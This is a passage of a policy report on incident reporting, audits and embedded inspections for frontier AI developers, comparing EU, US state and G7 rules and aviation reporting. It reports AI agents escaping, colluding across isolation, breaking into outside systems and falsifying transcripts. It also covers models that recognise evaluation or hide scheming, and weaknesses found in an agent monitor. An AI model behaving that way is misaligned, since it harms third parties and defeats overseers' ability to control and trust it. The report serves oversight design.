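The deadline is shorter for a breach than for a death, presumably because an intruder can keep spreading. In each case the developer has to report as soon as it reasonably suspects that its model was involved. It can analyze the causes later, but must send updates every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident.

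Article 78 of the Act requires authorities to safeguard trade secrets, source code and national security, to ask only for data that is "strictly necessary", and to delete it once they no longer need it (text in the Future of Life Institute's *Article 78*). An analysis on Oxford Law Blogs (2025) argues that the article favours secrecy over scrutiny. That worry is fair for additional requests, since a developer can dispute whether each one is strictly necessary, but it applies less to the reports that signatories have already agreed to file. Deletion may be a bigger problem for a global regime, because authorities can use an old declaration to expose a later lie only if somebody has kept it. The code leaves record-keeping largely to the developer, which must keep its incident records for at least five years.

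### What three American states require

California's *SB 53* (2025), in force since January 2026, applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and adds duties for those with annual revenue above $500 million. These large developers must publish a safety framework and follow it, explain any major change to it within 30 days, and summarise their risk assessments when they release a model. About every three months, they also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from models they use internally.

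A developer has 15 days from discovery to report a "critical safety incident", or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. The state only has to ask for the date, why the incident qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether it involved internal use. Incident reports are exempt from the state's public-records law. In the documents it publishes, a developer may redact trade secrets and anything that would endanger cybersecurity, public safety or national security. It must describe what it removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted version for five years. A large developer that fails to report can be fined up to $1 million, which is at most 0.2% of its annual revenue.

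New York and Illinois copied most of California's definitions but shortened the deadline to 72 hours. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final New York law on 27 March, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Under the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, the 72 hours start when a developer has enough facts to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred. The act also bars large developers from operating in the state without a current disclosure statement naming their main owners and three contacts.

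Illinois followed on 7 July, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). The engrossed bill, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, requires annual independent audits from 2028. The Illinois Senate Democrats' *Edly-Allen's landmark AI safety law to address catastrophic risks* confirms that the signed law requires audits and sets the 72-hour deadline.

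### The voluntary G7 reports

The G7 agreed on a code of conduct for developers of advanced AI in October 2023, as part of its Hiroshima AI Process. In February 2025 the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy democracies, opened a reporting framework for the code. Companies answer a questionnaire on subjects such as how they identify risks, secure their systems and manage incidents, and the OECD publishes the answers. It published the first ones in April 2025.

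The OECD doesn't verify the answers, and companies face no penalty for staying out. A reader can learn what procedure a company has for incidents but not whether it has had any. Since all the answers are public, companies also have no reason to include sensitive facts. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) argues that transparency alone cannot justify trust in the most advanced systems, because many of the relevant details are legitimately confidential. Still, the framework uses the same questions for companies in several countries, which none of the laws above does.

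| Rule | Status in December 2026 | Who reports | Routine reports | Incident notices | Recipient and protection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and code | In force; signing the code is voluntary | Developers of models above 10²⁵ operations on the EU market | Notification within two weeks; signatories add a full report on each model | Without undue delay; 2 to 15 days under the code | AI Office, sometimes national authorities; Article 78 |
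| California SB 53 | In force | Developers of models above 10²⁶ operations, with more duties for large ones | Public framework and release reports; confidential summaries on internal use | 15 days; 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Office of Emergency Services; exempt from public-records law |
| New York RAISE Act | From 1 January 2027 | As in California | As in California, plus a disclosure statement every two years | 72 hours; 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | An office in the Department of Financial Services; exempt from public-records law |
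| Illinois SB 315 | From 1 January 2027, some duties from 2028 | As in California | As in California, plus a yearly audit | 72 hours; 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Emergency Management Agency and Attorney General; exempt from public-records law |
| G7 Hiroshima framework | Voluntary | Any organisation that develops advanced AI | Answers to a questionnaire | None | The OECD, which publishes everything |

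### What a global body would still not learn

The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face shows how narrow some of these definitions are. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) traces it to an internal test at OpenAI. Under California law, the theft of weights or a loss of control is a critical safety incident only if it causes death or injury. Harm from a catastrophic risk also counts, but that term covers only dangers on the scale of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. The remaining category, a model deceiving its developer to escape controls, counts only if the deception occurs outside a test designed to provoke it and materially increases catastrophic risk. A developer could argue that a break-in that hurt nobody fits none of these categories.

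The EU code explicitly covers cyberattacks and models that copy themselves to outside computers. But Article 2 of the AI Act, as reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act EN Omnibus Redline*, exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. Yet the code asks signatories to track incidents "along the entire model lifecycle", so a developer and the AI Office could disagree about whether an incident involving an unreleased model must be reported. If an unreleased model copied itself to an outside computer during a test and hurt nobody, it could cross the red line in the running example without clearly triggering a duty to report in any of these jurisdictions.

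The thresholds differ as well. The 90-day training run from the earlier example, at 6.2 × 10²⁵ operations, would produce a model that the EU presumes to pose systemic risk, but the three American laws would not cover it. A global body that added up the national lists would be combining entries made under different rules.

Even an incident that qualified everywhere would reach the authorities at different times. Suppose a developer learns at 9 a.m. on Monday 1 March 2027 that its model has caused a serious cybersecurity breach that also meets the American definitions. The developer must notify New York and the two offices in Illinois by Thursday morning, the AI Office by Saturday, and California by Tuesday 16 March. The five offices would hold accounts of the same event written at different stages of the investigation. If lives were in imminent danger, the American deadlines would shorten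 to 24 hours.

Military work is largely missing from these reports. The AI Act excludes systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. The three American laws exclude risks from the federal government's lawful activity, and California's also does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a federal contract. The American laws cover companies' internal use better, through the quarterly summaries. A developer that has made no assessment has nothing to summarise, although it would then probably be violating its own framework.

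None of the offices has to pass its information abroad. Article 78 lets the Commission and EU member states exchange confidential information with regulators in other countries if they have a suitable confidentiality arrangement, but it doesn't mention international bodies. California's law lists who officials may send reports to, and all of them are American. New York's office may inform "other governmental entities", an undefined phrase that might include a foreign regulator. Parties to a red-lines treaty would therefore have to change their own laws to require their offices to forward information.

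Under New York's law, a developer that uses a federal reporting standard to meet its state duty must send the state a copy when it files with the federal authorities. A treaty could likewise require developers to file with the national authority and the global body at the same time, with a separate version for each. A government could then not hold back an embarrassing notice about its leading company.

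### How aviation collects reports of mistakes

Under Annex 13 to the Chicago Convention, the 1944 treaty on civil aviation, the country where an airliner crashes must notify the countries where the aircraft was registered, designed and built, the airline's home country, and the International Civil Aviation Organization. A preliminary report normally follows within 30 days. Investigators aim to prevent future accidents and leave it to the courts to decide who was at fault.

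A crash is hard to hide, but often only the crew knows about a near miss. In December 1974, a TWA airliner approaching Dulles airport near Washington descended too early and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake and narrowly missed the ground. United warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach pilots at TWA.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) set up what is now called the Aviation Safety Reporting System in 1975. Pilots hesitated to confess mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences, so in 1976 NASA took over collecting the reports. NASA had aviation experts but no power to punish anyone. The FAA still pays for most of the programme.

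For example, a pilot who flies through her assigned altitude can report it to NASA within ten days. NASA returns the part of the form with her name on it, stamped with the date, as proof that she filed. Analysts read the report and may phone her for details. They then remove names and make dates, places and other identifying details less specific. NASA alerts the FAA and others to urgent hazards and puts many of the anonymous reports into a public database.

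If the FAA learns of the mistake from another source, it can still record a violation. But it will not fine her or suspend her licence if she shows the stamped slip and the violation was inadvertent, involved no crime or accident, and did not show that she was unfit to fly. She must also have had no violation on her record in the previous five years. FAA rules separately bar the agency from using her report as evidence against her, except after an accident or a crime.

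The programme has received more than two million reports, recently about 100,000 a year, and NASA says it has never revealed who filed one. The reports are much better for discovering that a hazard exists than for measuring how common a mistake is, which they cannot do. Airline pilots file most of them, and NASA does not verify them. Pilots also have more reason to file when they think radar has recorded the error, because they may need the slip. If reports about an airport rise from 100 to 200 in a year, pilots may have made twice as many mistakes, or they may have made the same number and reported 20% of them instead of 10%.

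### Whether this can work with a few developers

Each report to NASA comes from one of several hundred thousand American pilots, so removing the name and a few details usually hides the author. A global AI regime might at first cover only about ten developers. Suppose an anonymous entry mentions a coding agent, which six of them sell, and a data centre with more than 50,000 chips, which only two of those six own. Outsiders can narrow the source to two companies, and the company that didn't have the incident knows it was the other. From 2027, California has to publish anonymous, aggregated information about incidents, and it will face this problem if it receives only two or three reports.

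Combining several years of data or leaving out more details would help, but readers would learn less. Staff identities are hardly easier to hide. An engineer may be one of 5,000 employees, but if only six people saw the incident, her employer will have a short list of suspects.

None of the four laws copies NASA's separation from the regulator, though it is easier to copy than NASA's anonymity. In Illinois, incident notices go directly to the Attorney General, who alone can sue for penalties. New York's office must consider sending reports to the state's Attorney General. In the EU, incident reports go to the AI Office, which is part of the Commission, the body that enforces the rules for general-purpose models. The Commission has made clear that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. That gives developers some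 reassurance, though they could still be fined.

A global regime could have developers report near misses to a technical institute with no power to impose penalties or judge compliance. The institute would help each developer find the cause and warn other developers whose models might fail in the same way. Since the institute would know who filed each report, the regime would protect developers by limiting how reports are used. If a developer reported within ten days, nobody could use the report as evidence against it or fine it for the near miss.

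The waiver would need to be narrower than the one for pilots. A pilot who strays from an assigned altitude has usually made an honest mistake, whereas a company may have decided to save money on monitoring. If the waiver covered such decisions, the company could keep taking the same risk and file a report each time. It should therefore exclude deliberate choices and repeated failures with the same cause. It should also exclude any case in which a model crossed a red line. Those cases would go to the national authority and the global body, because other states are unlikely to join a regime that lets a company admit a breach in private and carry on as before.

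### A model declaration

A developer would file the following form, which no existing body uses, before any training run that it expects to exceed 10²⁵ operations, one-tenth of an assumed limit of 10²⁶. The EU's threshold is also 10²⁵, so the developer could reuse much of the information in its EU notification. The AI Act also offers a small precedent for giving recipients different versions. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 53 Obligations for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models* shows that developers must prepare one set of documents for the authorities and another for companies that build on their models.

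| Field | National authority | Global body | Other states | Public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer, future controller of the model, and the manager who signs | All | All | Developer | Developer and signatory, after release |
| Identifier of the model and of earlier models it builds on or learns from | All | All | None | Commercial name, after release |
| Start date and planned end date | All | All | None | None |
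| Location, number and type of chips, and their peak speed | All | All, except at secret sites, where inspectors ask agreed questions | None | Number of secret sites |
| Expected utilisation | All | Inspectors may see it on site | None | None |
| Total operations, planned and later measured | All | All | Whether the total is within the limit | Whether the total is within the limit |
| Other runs and training stages that contribute to the model | All | All | None | None |
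| Tests for red lines: date, tester, version of the model, result | All | All, without the test questions | The finding on compliance | The finding on compliance |
| Anything withheld, with the reason and who holds it | All | All, except the secret itself | Number of items | Number of items |

The developer would update the form within five working days if a date, a site or the planned total changed, and complete it when training ended. If the developer extended the 90-day run in the earlier example by two months, it would have to file the new end date shortly after deciding to do so. This would give the global body up to 55 days' warning before the run crossed 10²⁶ operations.

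The global body needs the row on other runs and stages to add up the three training runs in three countries from the earlier example. Each authority would see that its local run contributes to a larger model, and the body would match the runs by the model's identifier. A dishonest developer could use three identifiers, so inspectors would still have to examine some runs on site. But the developer would have signed three false declarations, and an employee or a leaked message could expose any of them.

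### A model incident notice

Negotiators could adapt existing forms for the incident notice. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, drew on transport, health care and cybersecurity to propose the basic components of an AI incident report, including the type of incident, the severity of the harm and the circumstances. The EU's *Reporting Template* (2025), from a draft for high-risk systems, allows preliminary conclusions in early reports and leaves root causes to the final one. Developers need that extra time because one that has to explain the cause within three days will either guess or file late.

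*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) leaves out incidents in which outsiders compromise an AI system, though it notes that they can be related to the harms it covers. The July escape was both a security incident for Hugging Face and a loss of control for OpenAI. With a single form for both kinds of incident, a developer would not have to decide during an emergency which kind to report.

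In the proposal below, the first notice is due within 72 hours of a reasonable belief that a model has crossed a red line, or within 24 hours if people are in danger. Near misses with no continuing danger would go to the technical institute on the same form.

| Field | Due | National authority | Global body | Other states | Public |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer and a contact who answers day and night | First notice | All | All | Developer, if the incident affects them | Developer, after the danger has passed |
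| When it began, when staff noticed, whether it continues | First notice | All | All | Whether it continues | Month |
| What happened, in plain words | First notice | All | All, without names of users or staff | What they need to protect themselves | Summary, after repairs |
| Which red line, and whether the model crossed it | First notice | All | All | All | The global body's finding |
| Model and version, and whether it was in testing, internal use, public use or state use | First notice | All | All, without details of state use | None | Commercial name, if on sale |
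| People hurt, damage done, or what prevented harm | First notice | All | Counts | Counts for their own territory | Totals, if they identify nobody |
| Outside computers and companies affected | First notice | All | Number and countries | All on their own territory | Number |
| Steps taken, records preserved, help needed | First notice | All | All | Requests for their help | Summary, after repairs |
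| Details that would let someone repeat the incident | On request | Specialists | Specialists with clearance | Only what their defence requires | None |
| Cause, and changes made since | Within 60 days of the incident's end | All | All, with trade secrets shown on site only | Summary | Summary |

Other states would see more of the incident notice than of the declaration, because their own networks may be at risk. If a hospital computer receives a copy of an escaped model, the hospital's country needs that computer's address within hours, but it doesn't need to know how the developer trained the model.

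### How reporting goes wrong

Overreporting is a danger mainly where software decides what to flag. Suppose ten developers each run a million agent sessions a day, and their monitors flag one session in 10,000. That makes 1,000 flags a day, or 365,000 a year, more than three times what NASA receives. If each flag produced a notice, a serious one could easily go unread. Developers should report minor flags only as monthly totals by type, and send a notice when a person has looked at a flag and found reason to think a model crossed or nearly crossed a red line. Because developers would be deciding which flags to dismiss, inspectors would need to review a sample of the dismissed ones.

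Vague wording can make a notice useless even when it is on time. A developer might write: "During routine testing, a research model exhibited unexpected network behaviour, which staff promptly contained." This could describe almost anything. A usable version would be: "On 4 March a model under test installed a working copy of itself on a rented computer in another country. The copy ran for 11 hours. We have deleted it and do not yet know whether it made others." This version contains no trade secret and makes clear what the developer doesn't know. The form can encourage such answers by providing separate boxes for times, places and numbers, and by allowing "not yet known" as an answer that the developer must replace later.

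A developer that controls when the reporting period starts may be able to report late without breaking the rules. Suppose an engineer reads an alarming log on 3 March and an internal inquiry confirms the incident on 24 March. If the log was enough to support a reasonable belief that an incident had occurred, New York's deadline is 6 March. A developer in California could argue that it discovered the incident only on 24 March and has until 8 April. New York's wording is therefore better for a treaty, although lawyers can dispute what is reasonable. States may also be late in forwarding notices, as some are with their chemical declarations, so the global body should record when each notice left the developer and when it arrived.

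Near misses are the most likely to go unreported, because current law mostly does not require reports of them. The European Commission's draft guidelines, *Bozza di linee guida Commissione UE 23 settembre 2025* (2025), note that the AI Act defines "serious incident" but not "incident". Under the EU code, signatories should update a model's report after a near miss that seriously undermines their case that the risks are acceptable, and should include related near misses when they report a serious incident, but the code has no separate notice for near misses. The American definitions mostly require that someone has been hurt. Rules like these would have captured the TWA crash in 1974 but not the United flight's near miss six weeks earlier.

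Every covered developer could file a signed monthly count of near misses, even when the count is zero, to make hiding an event riskier. A company that fails to mention an event can later say it did not think the event qualified, but an engineer's messages or a complaint from a hacked company can prove a signed zero false. The count would need a definition as exact as the red line's, such as any test in which a model gained access to an outside computer, whether or not it copied itself there. A developer with weak monitoring could still honestly report zero every month, so the global body should treat a long run of zeros from a large developer as a reason to visit.

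## Inspecting from inside the developer

Developers can't declare or report what they haven't noticed. In the Hugging Face case, OpenAI took at least a week after the first problematic behaviour to realise that its own models were responsible, according to The Decoder. By then Hugging Face had contacted the FBI. Anthropic later disclosed that its models had broken into three organisations' systems during security tests. It did not notice at first, according to Charnock and colleagues.

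To judge whether a developer would notice an escape, an outsider has to examine its monitoring software, the resulting alerts and how staff respond to them, none of which is public. Developers accept outside checks in principle. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body, writes that such checks can help confirm safety claims, add independent methods and supplement in-house expertise, but it recommends them only "where appropriate".

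### What a public interface hides

Most outside evaluators test a model through an API, a connection for sending requests and receiving the model's answers. In the self-copying example, they could run the standard test 300 times this way and count the successes. The result would apply only to the model version, tools and safeguards in use during the test.

Brundage and colleagues describe four ways in which such a result can be correct and still mislead:

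- The developer may run other models that the testers never see, such as research versions or in-house tools with wider permissions than the public product.
- It may relax a filter or add a tool after the test.
- Parts that are safe separately may be dangerous together. A model that refuses a harmful request in a chat may still help to carry it out as part of an agent that performs many small steps.
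- The developer may protect its public service well but store the weights carelessly, and a thief could then run the model without the safeguards that the testers examined.

They conclude that auditors should examine the whole company, including its computing hardware and the way its managers make decisions.

A test of the finished model can also miss what happened during training. Charnock and colleagues cite measurements of OpenAI's o3, which mentioned that it might be under evaluation in 2% of cases early in one stage of training and in more than 20% later. They warn that a model may learn to scheme during training and then stop revealing it in its written reasoning. Evaluators could track such changes by testing copies saved during training, but developers rarely offer these through an API. Apollo Research (2026), which tests models for deception, warns that without deeper access, governments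 and outside evaluators may soon struggle to verify claims about loss of control.

### How much an audit takes on trust

Brundage and colleagues sort audits into four AI Assurance Levels (AALs). At each higher level, the auditor relies less on the company's word.

| Level | What the auditor takes on trust | What the conclusions cover | Feasibility, as judged in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Much of the information the company supplies | Mainly one system | The best of current practice, and the proposed minimum for frontier AI |
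| AAL-2 | Fewer of the company's statements, because the auditor sees more non-public evidence | Risks across the company | A near-term goal for the most advanced developers |
| AAL-3 | Fewer assumptions than at AAL-2 | The full range of relevant systems, practices and risks | Not yet feasible |
| AAL-4 | Nothing that could conceal a significant deception | The same range, with significant deception ruled out | Not yet feasible |

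They consider METR's review of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by its models to be one of the first AAL-1 audits. METR is a research organisation that evaluates AI systems.

Rival states would want something close to AAL-4, since an audit that relies on the company's honesty would be little use to a government that suspects cheating. The auditors would have to rule out that the company was running a model on undeclared chips, had shown them a weaker version, had edited its logs or had coached its staff. Brundage and colleagues consider records of computing use especially important at the higher levels. If a company can't explain what its chips were doing, it may have lost track of its own work or be misleading the auditors.

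Compute accounting can expose a large hidden training run more easily than a small change to an existing model. In the earlier example, a developer with one 20,000-chip centre had to account for 60% of a year's chip-hours to rule out a secret run of 10²⁶ operations. Suppose the developer instead trained an approved model further to give it a forbidden skill, using 1% of the computation in the 90-day run. This would occupy the centre for about 22 hours, so the developer would have to account for about 99.75% of the year's chip-hours to rule it out.

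### The first two embedded assessments

In an embedded assessment, outside evaluators get much the same access to a developer's systems, staff and documents as an employee has, usually while working in its offices. METR ran the first one at Anthropic in early 2026 and the second at OpenAI that summer, with help from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation.

One METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of the software that Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents, according to an account METR published on 26 March. The employee found several weaknesses that Anthropic had not known about. METR described one as "highly non-obvious" to anyone without specific knowledge of Anthropic's systems, so a test through the API would probably have missed it. Anthropic fixed another within 24 hours. But METR's account does not mention any test of how staff handled alerts, or describe what would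 have happened if Anthropic had declined to fix a problem.

At the time, METR was also conducting a broader survey for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI answered detailed questions about their internal use of AI. The survey allowed some comparison between companies, whereas the three-week visit could test whether one company's safeguards worked.

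The OpenAI assessment was an investigation of the Hugging Face incident. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that two METR employees and one from Redwood worked at OpenAI for six days. OpenAI had planned a two-day visit, from 29 to 31 July, but invited the team back on 5 and 6 August and on 15 and 16 August. The team spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers and found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep apart, had communicated with one another. About 700 of them took part in the attack.

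The extra visits greatly improved the evidence. At first the team had about 285 transcripts of agents' work, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. After the team pointed out gaps, OpenAI supplied a broader set, bringing the total to about 1,300. The team didn't learn until the third visit that a term it had taken for a stage of the agents' project was the name of one of the agents.

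To check whether the records were complete, the team picked 100 of the agents' messages at random and looked for the transcript in which each was written. It concluded that the agents in its transcripts wrote well over 95% of the relevant messages. A sample of 100 is large enough, since if 5% of the messages had no transcript, the chance of picking none of them would be only about 0.6%. But both sets of records came from OpenAI, so the comparison was better suited to finding accidental gaps than deliberate ones. The agents had also falsified small parts of about 7% of the transcripts, so even an honest developer may give inspectors unreliable records.

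Under the terms of the visit, the team also could not question the main model involved, which OpenAI had deactivated, or search OpenAI's infrastructure directly. The transcripts were so long that the team relied on AI agents to read most of them, and it sometimes took a while to notice the agents' mistakes.

OpenAI and the team agreed on seven questions, mostly about what the agents did and why. They excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the security breach and the planned repairs. The investigation also covered events only up to 13 July, although agents later compromised some of OpenAI's infrastructure. A foreign government reading the report would learn a great deal about how the agents behaved, but not whether OpenAI could prevent another escape.

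By September, the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI had promised to host embedded evaluators, and Anthropic's Dario Amodei had promised the evaluators "ongoing access". These commitments are voluntary, so a company could presumably withdraw them when it most needed scrutiny.

### Terms to settle before a visit

Charnock and colleagues want developers and evaluators to agree on the terms in advance, because a developer could otherwise restrict access as soon as evaluators found something awkward. Most of the terms protect one side but put the other at some disadvantage.

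**Scope.** An agreed list of questions and systems keeps evaluators away from unrelated work and lets the developer work out which staff it will need. But it also stops evaluators from following evidence beyond it, as the 13 July cut-off did. Charnock and colleagues would therefore let evaluators request more access when they find something unexpected.

One proposal would let evaluators see what the developer's own risk assessors or senior alignment researchers see. Evaluators could then compare documents with the systems and with what staff say. Testing the systems directly may disrupt real work or set off false alarms. A developer can label the evaluators' activity so that staff ignore these alarms, but the test then no longer shows how staff would respond to a real alarm.

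**Reasons for refusal.** The developer would grant any relevant request unless it gave the evaluator a specific reason for refusing. This protects real secrets and makes vague excuses harder, but arguments over refusals could use up much of a short visit. A treaty could also require a developer that refuses a request to offer another way of answering the question, as managed access does.

**Devices and premises.** Evaluators could use company laptops, work in a separate room and take no copies away. In American patent cases, for example, experts read an opponent's source code on a secured computer at the offices of its lawyers, who log each session. These rules protect against theft and against hackers intercepting remote access. But a developer that logs every file an evaluator opens can work out what the evaluator suspects. A neutral third party could hold the evaluator's notes, although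 somebody would still have to check them for secrets before they left the building.

**Vetting.** Background checks make it harder for a spy or a competitor's agent to join the inspection team. They also take time and shrink an already small pool of experts. Without a list of people who have already passed, unannounced visits would be nearly impossible.

**Cooling-off periods.** Evaluators would have to wait before taking a job with the developer or one of its competitors. This would protect trade secrets and remove a reason to go easy on a future employer. Certain senior bank examiners in the United States must wait a year before working for a bank they supervised. A year-long wait would exclude AI specialists from many of the best jobs in their field, making evaluators harder to recruit. Charnock and colleagues point out that a developer's own staff may be free to join a competitor directly,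 so evaluators bound by strict rules might be the smaller risk.

**Legal protection.** The developer would promise not to sue evaluators for honest work within the agreed scope, so that they don't soften their conclusions for fear of a lawsuit. The boundary is hard to define, and evaluators may avoid useful tests close to it. Developers also worry that a court may demand an evaluator's records. A US federal court, for example, ordered the bank Capital One to hand over a consultant's report on a data breach. The agreement can require evaluators to warn the developer of such demands and seek confidential treatment, but the developer may still withhold its most revealing documents from them.

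**Escalation.** Evaluators would first report a serious problem to a named senior employee, then to the board, and in exceptional cases to a government body. This protects the public when managers ignore a finding. Developers may be less willing to volunteer for an assessment if the evaluators can go to the government, but their reluctance would matter less under a treaty that made assessments mandatory.

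The parties must also decide how long evaluators stay. Charnock and colleagues prefer a permanent presence because developers change their systems often. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, for instance, stations at least two resident inspectors at each nuclear plant. Permanent evaluators would know the systems well and could check whether repairs last, but they might grow too close to the people they assess.

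### Matching safeguards to access

Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026) identify the security risks of each kind of access in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*. They wrote the paper for RUSI, a British defence think tank, with support from Google, after consulting 39 experts. The table below lists the risks they rate as high for the main kinds of access, with examples of the controls they suggest.

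| What the evaluator can reach | High risks | Examples of controls |
|---|---|---|
| The model's answers | Ways around its safeguards | A time limit on testing; rules for disclosing flaws |
| The weights and internal activity, to read | Theft; accidental exposure | A sealed environment that blocks copying |
| The weights, to change | Tampering; loss of safeguards; misuse; access that continues after the assessment | Isolated copies for retraining; passwords that expire automatically |
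| Training data | Reconstruction of the developer's methods; accidental exposure | Access only to the parts the evaluator needs |
| Test results | Accidental exposure | Secure storage; training for evaluators |
| Computing infrastructure | Stolen passwords; access that continues after the assessment | Physical security keys; checks for unused accounts |

These ratings are provisional, since they rest mostly on expert judgement. Still, the framework helps a developer and an evaluator discuss a particular danger instead of arguing about openness in general. It also makes the developer responsible for most technical controls, and both sides responsible for the contract and much of the procedure. Evaluators, for example, need their own rules for storing transcripts.

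Models can leak without espionage. In 2023 Meta gave approved researchers copies of its LLaMA model, and the full model, including its weights, soon appeared on a public file-sharing network. If the researchers had worked on Meta's own machines, they would have had no copy that could leak. But on-site work doesn't remove every risk in the table. An evaluator may need to retrain a model to find out whether it can copy itself once its training to refuse has been removed, and Hurel and colleagues consider the ability to change weights the riskiest kind of access. The developer could instead prepare a version without safeguards, but the evaluator would then have to trust that it was otherwise the same model.

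The framework covers private evaluators and independent researchers, but not government regulators. It also proposes a common vocabulary for levels of access, shared security standards and regular revision as evidence accumulates. RUSI's *Key Takeaways on the Challenges in Frontier AI Governance* reports that access still depends largely on private companies and has no shared definition. A treaty would have to define access, because otherwise two developers could both claim to grant "full access" and mean different things.

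### When the inspector answers to a global body

Governments already cooperate on testing AI, but not on inspecting each other's companies. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science develops testing methods and has ten members, including the United States, Britain and the European Union, according to Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI, 2026). China is not a member, but it now has its own institute, CEPA reports.

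The first dispute would be over inspectors' nationality. In nuclear safeguards, a state must consent to each inspector, partly to protect industrial secrets, and may send escorts along. The same consent rule for AI would let the United States reject Chinese inspectors and China reject American ones, even though many of the best-qualified people probably come from those two countries. An inspection body that recruited only from other countries would need years to train enough specialists. States could also reject inspectors to obstruct inspections, so a treaty might limit how many candidates a state may refuse.

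*Security clearances* would restrict inspectors further. National institutes can draw on secret information about threats, which may improve their tests for dangerous knowledge of weapons. Governments would be very unlikely to share these tests with an international team. The host country's institute could run the secret tests while the global body's inspectors confirmed that it was testing the right model. Other states would then have to accept the results without seeing the questions.

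International inspectors also pose a different *espionage* risk from private evaluators. A private evaluator might sell what she learned to a competitor, which a cooling-off period addresses. An international inspector's own government could question her about what she saw, and no employment contract can prevent that. Charnock and colleagues point out that people inside a developer also pick up informal knowledge, such as how engineers approach a problem, and may overhear conversations unrelated to the assessment. Inspectors learn more the longer they stay, so a permanent presence, which is best for safety, also carries the greatest espionage risk.

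As a compromise, evaluators whom the host state accepts could stay at the developer all year, and the global body could send small teams for a few days to repeat some of the evaluators' tests and interview staff. Rivals would trust this less than a permanent international team, but the visitors could still catch careless or dishonest work by the resident evaluators.

*Immunity* would protect inspectors from a government that wanted to punish them for an unwelcome finding. A treaty could also keep their notes out of national courts, easing the worry raised by the Capital One case. But a developer can sue a private evaluator who breaks a confidentiality agreement, and it could not sue an inspector with immunity. So the treaty would have to specify when the global body must waive immunity, as well as provide the compensation discussed earlier.

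Such a body could spend more on computing than on salaries. The team at OpenAI used about $400,000 of computing in six days, or roughly $67,000 a day. At that rate, 250 working days would cost almost $17 million per developer. Routine monitoring should need much less computing than an emergency investigation, but a body that oversaw ten developers would still need a substantial budget.

OpenAI provided the computing free of charge. The team also used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse the transcripts, even though some of the agents in the incident ran on that model. METR warns that the analysing agents' biases probably affected METR's impressions. A global body would want a tool that the inspected company did not make. Sending the transcripts to a competitor's model could expose trade secrets, so inspectors might bring an openly available model and run it on a machine that stays on site, though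 it may be less capable.

### Auditors who depend on the companies they audit

METR took no payment from OpenAI for the investigation, apart from the free computing, but it acknowledges that its work depends on good relations with developers. It also knew that a harsh report might discourage them from inviting outsiders after future incidents. METR writes that these considerations influenced its decisions about drafting, editing and redaction, though it stands by its conclusions. Few auditors disclose such pressure, and there is no reason to think that others feel less of it.

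The proposed remedies mostly address money and personal ties. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to disclose their financial relationships, and standard terms that stop companies from shopping around for a lenient auditor. They also want cooling-off periods for people who move between developers and auditors in either direction. They propose an oversight body with the power to withdraw an auditor's accreditation, modelled on the one that supervises the auditors of American public companies. Charnock and colleagues add that evaluators should control the text of their reports and accept no payment that depends on the result. They suggest rotating evaluators between assessments or, where there are too few people for that, having colleagues who don't work at the developer review the findings.

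Some evaluators have adopted their own rules. SecureBio, which tests models for biological risks, follows rules that expand on a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of evaluation organisations. Publishing such rules lets outsiders complain when an evaluator breaks them, but it doesn't help an evaluator whom no developer invites.

Evaluators would have less reason to please developers if developers could not choose them. Under the Illinois law on yearly audits, each developer hires its own auditor, so a strict firm could still lose clients to a more lenient one. A global regime could instead charge every covered developer a fee, perhaps in proportion to its computing, and let the global body choose the evaluators. The body would still depend on the states that host the largest developers to collect the fees and admit its inspectors.

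## Proving compliance without revealing the secret

An evaluator who has worked inside a developer remembers what she saw, no matter who chose or pays her. For the most valuable secrets, especially model weights, both sides might prefer a check that lets no outsider see them. Cryptographers and chip makers have developed several ways to do this. Some are already on the market, but no international agreement on AI uses any of them.

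### Commit, check, release the answer

All these methods follow roughly the same pattern. The developer locks its records so that it can't change them later. A program that both sides have approved then checks the records where neither side can interfere, and reveals only the result. *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* (2026), a working paper from MIRI, adds a random challenge before the check. The verifier picks which records to examine, so the developer can't prepare only those.

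To make later changes to a record detectable, the developer keeps the file and hands over only a *commitment*, a short digital fingerprint of it. A standard function called SHA-256, for example, turns a file of any size into 64 characters. Changing even one of a model's trillion numbers changes the fingerprint completely, and nobody knows a practical way to make a second file with the same fingerprint.

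A fingerprint hides a record only if nobody can guess what the record contains. Nobody could guess a model's weights, but if the developer committed to the word "pass" or "fail", a rival could compute the fingerprints of both words and see which one matched. The developer therefore adds a long random number to each record before taking the fingerprint, and reveals that number only if it has to open the record.

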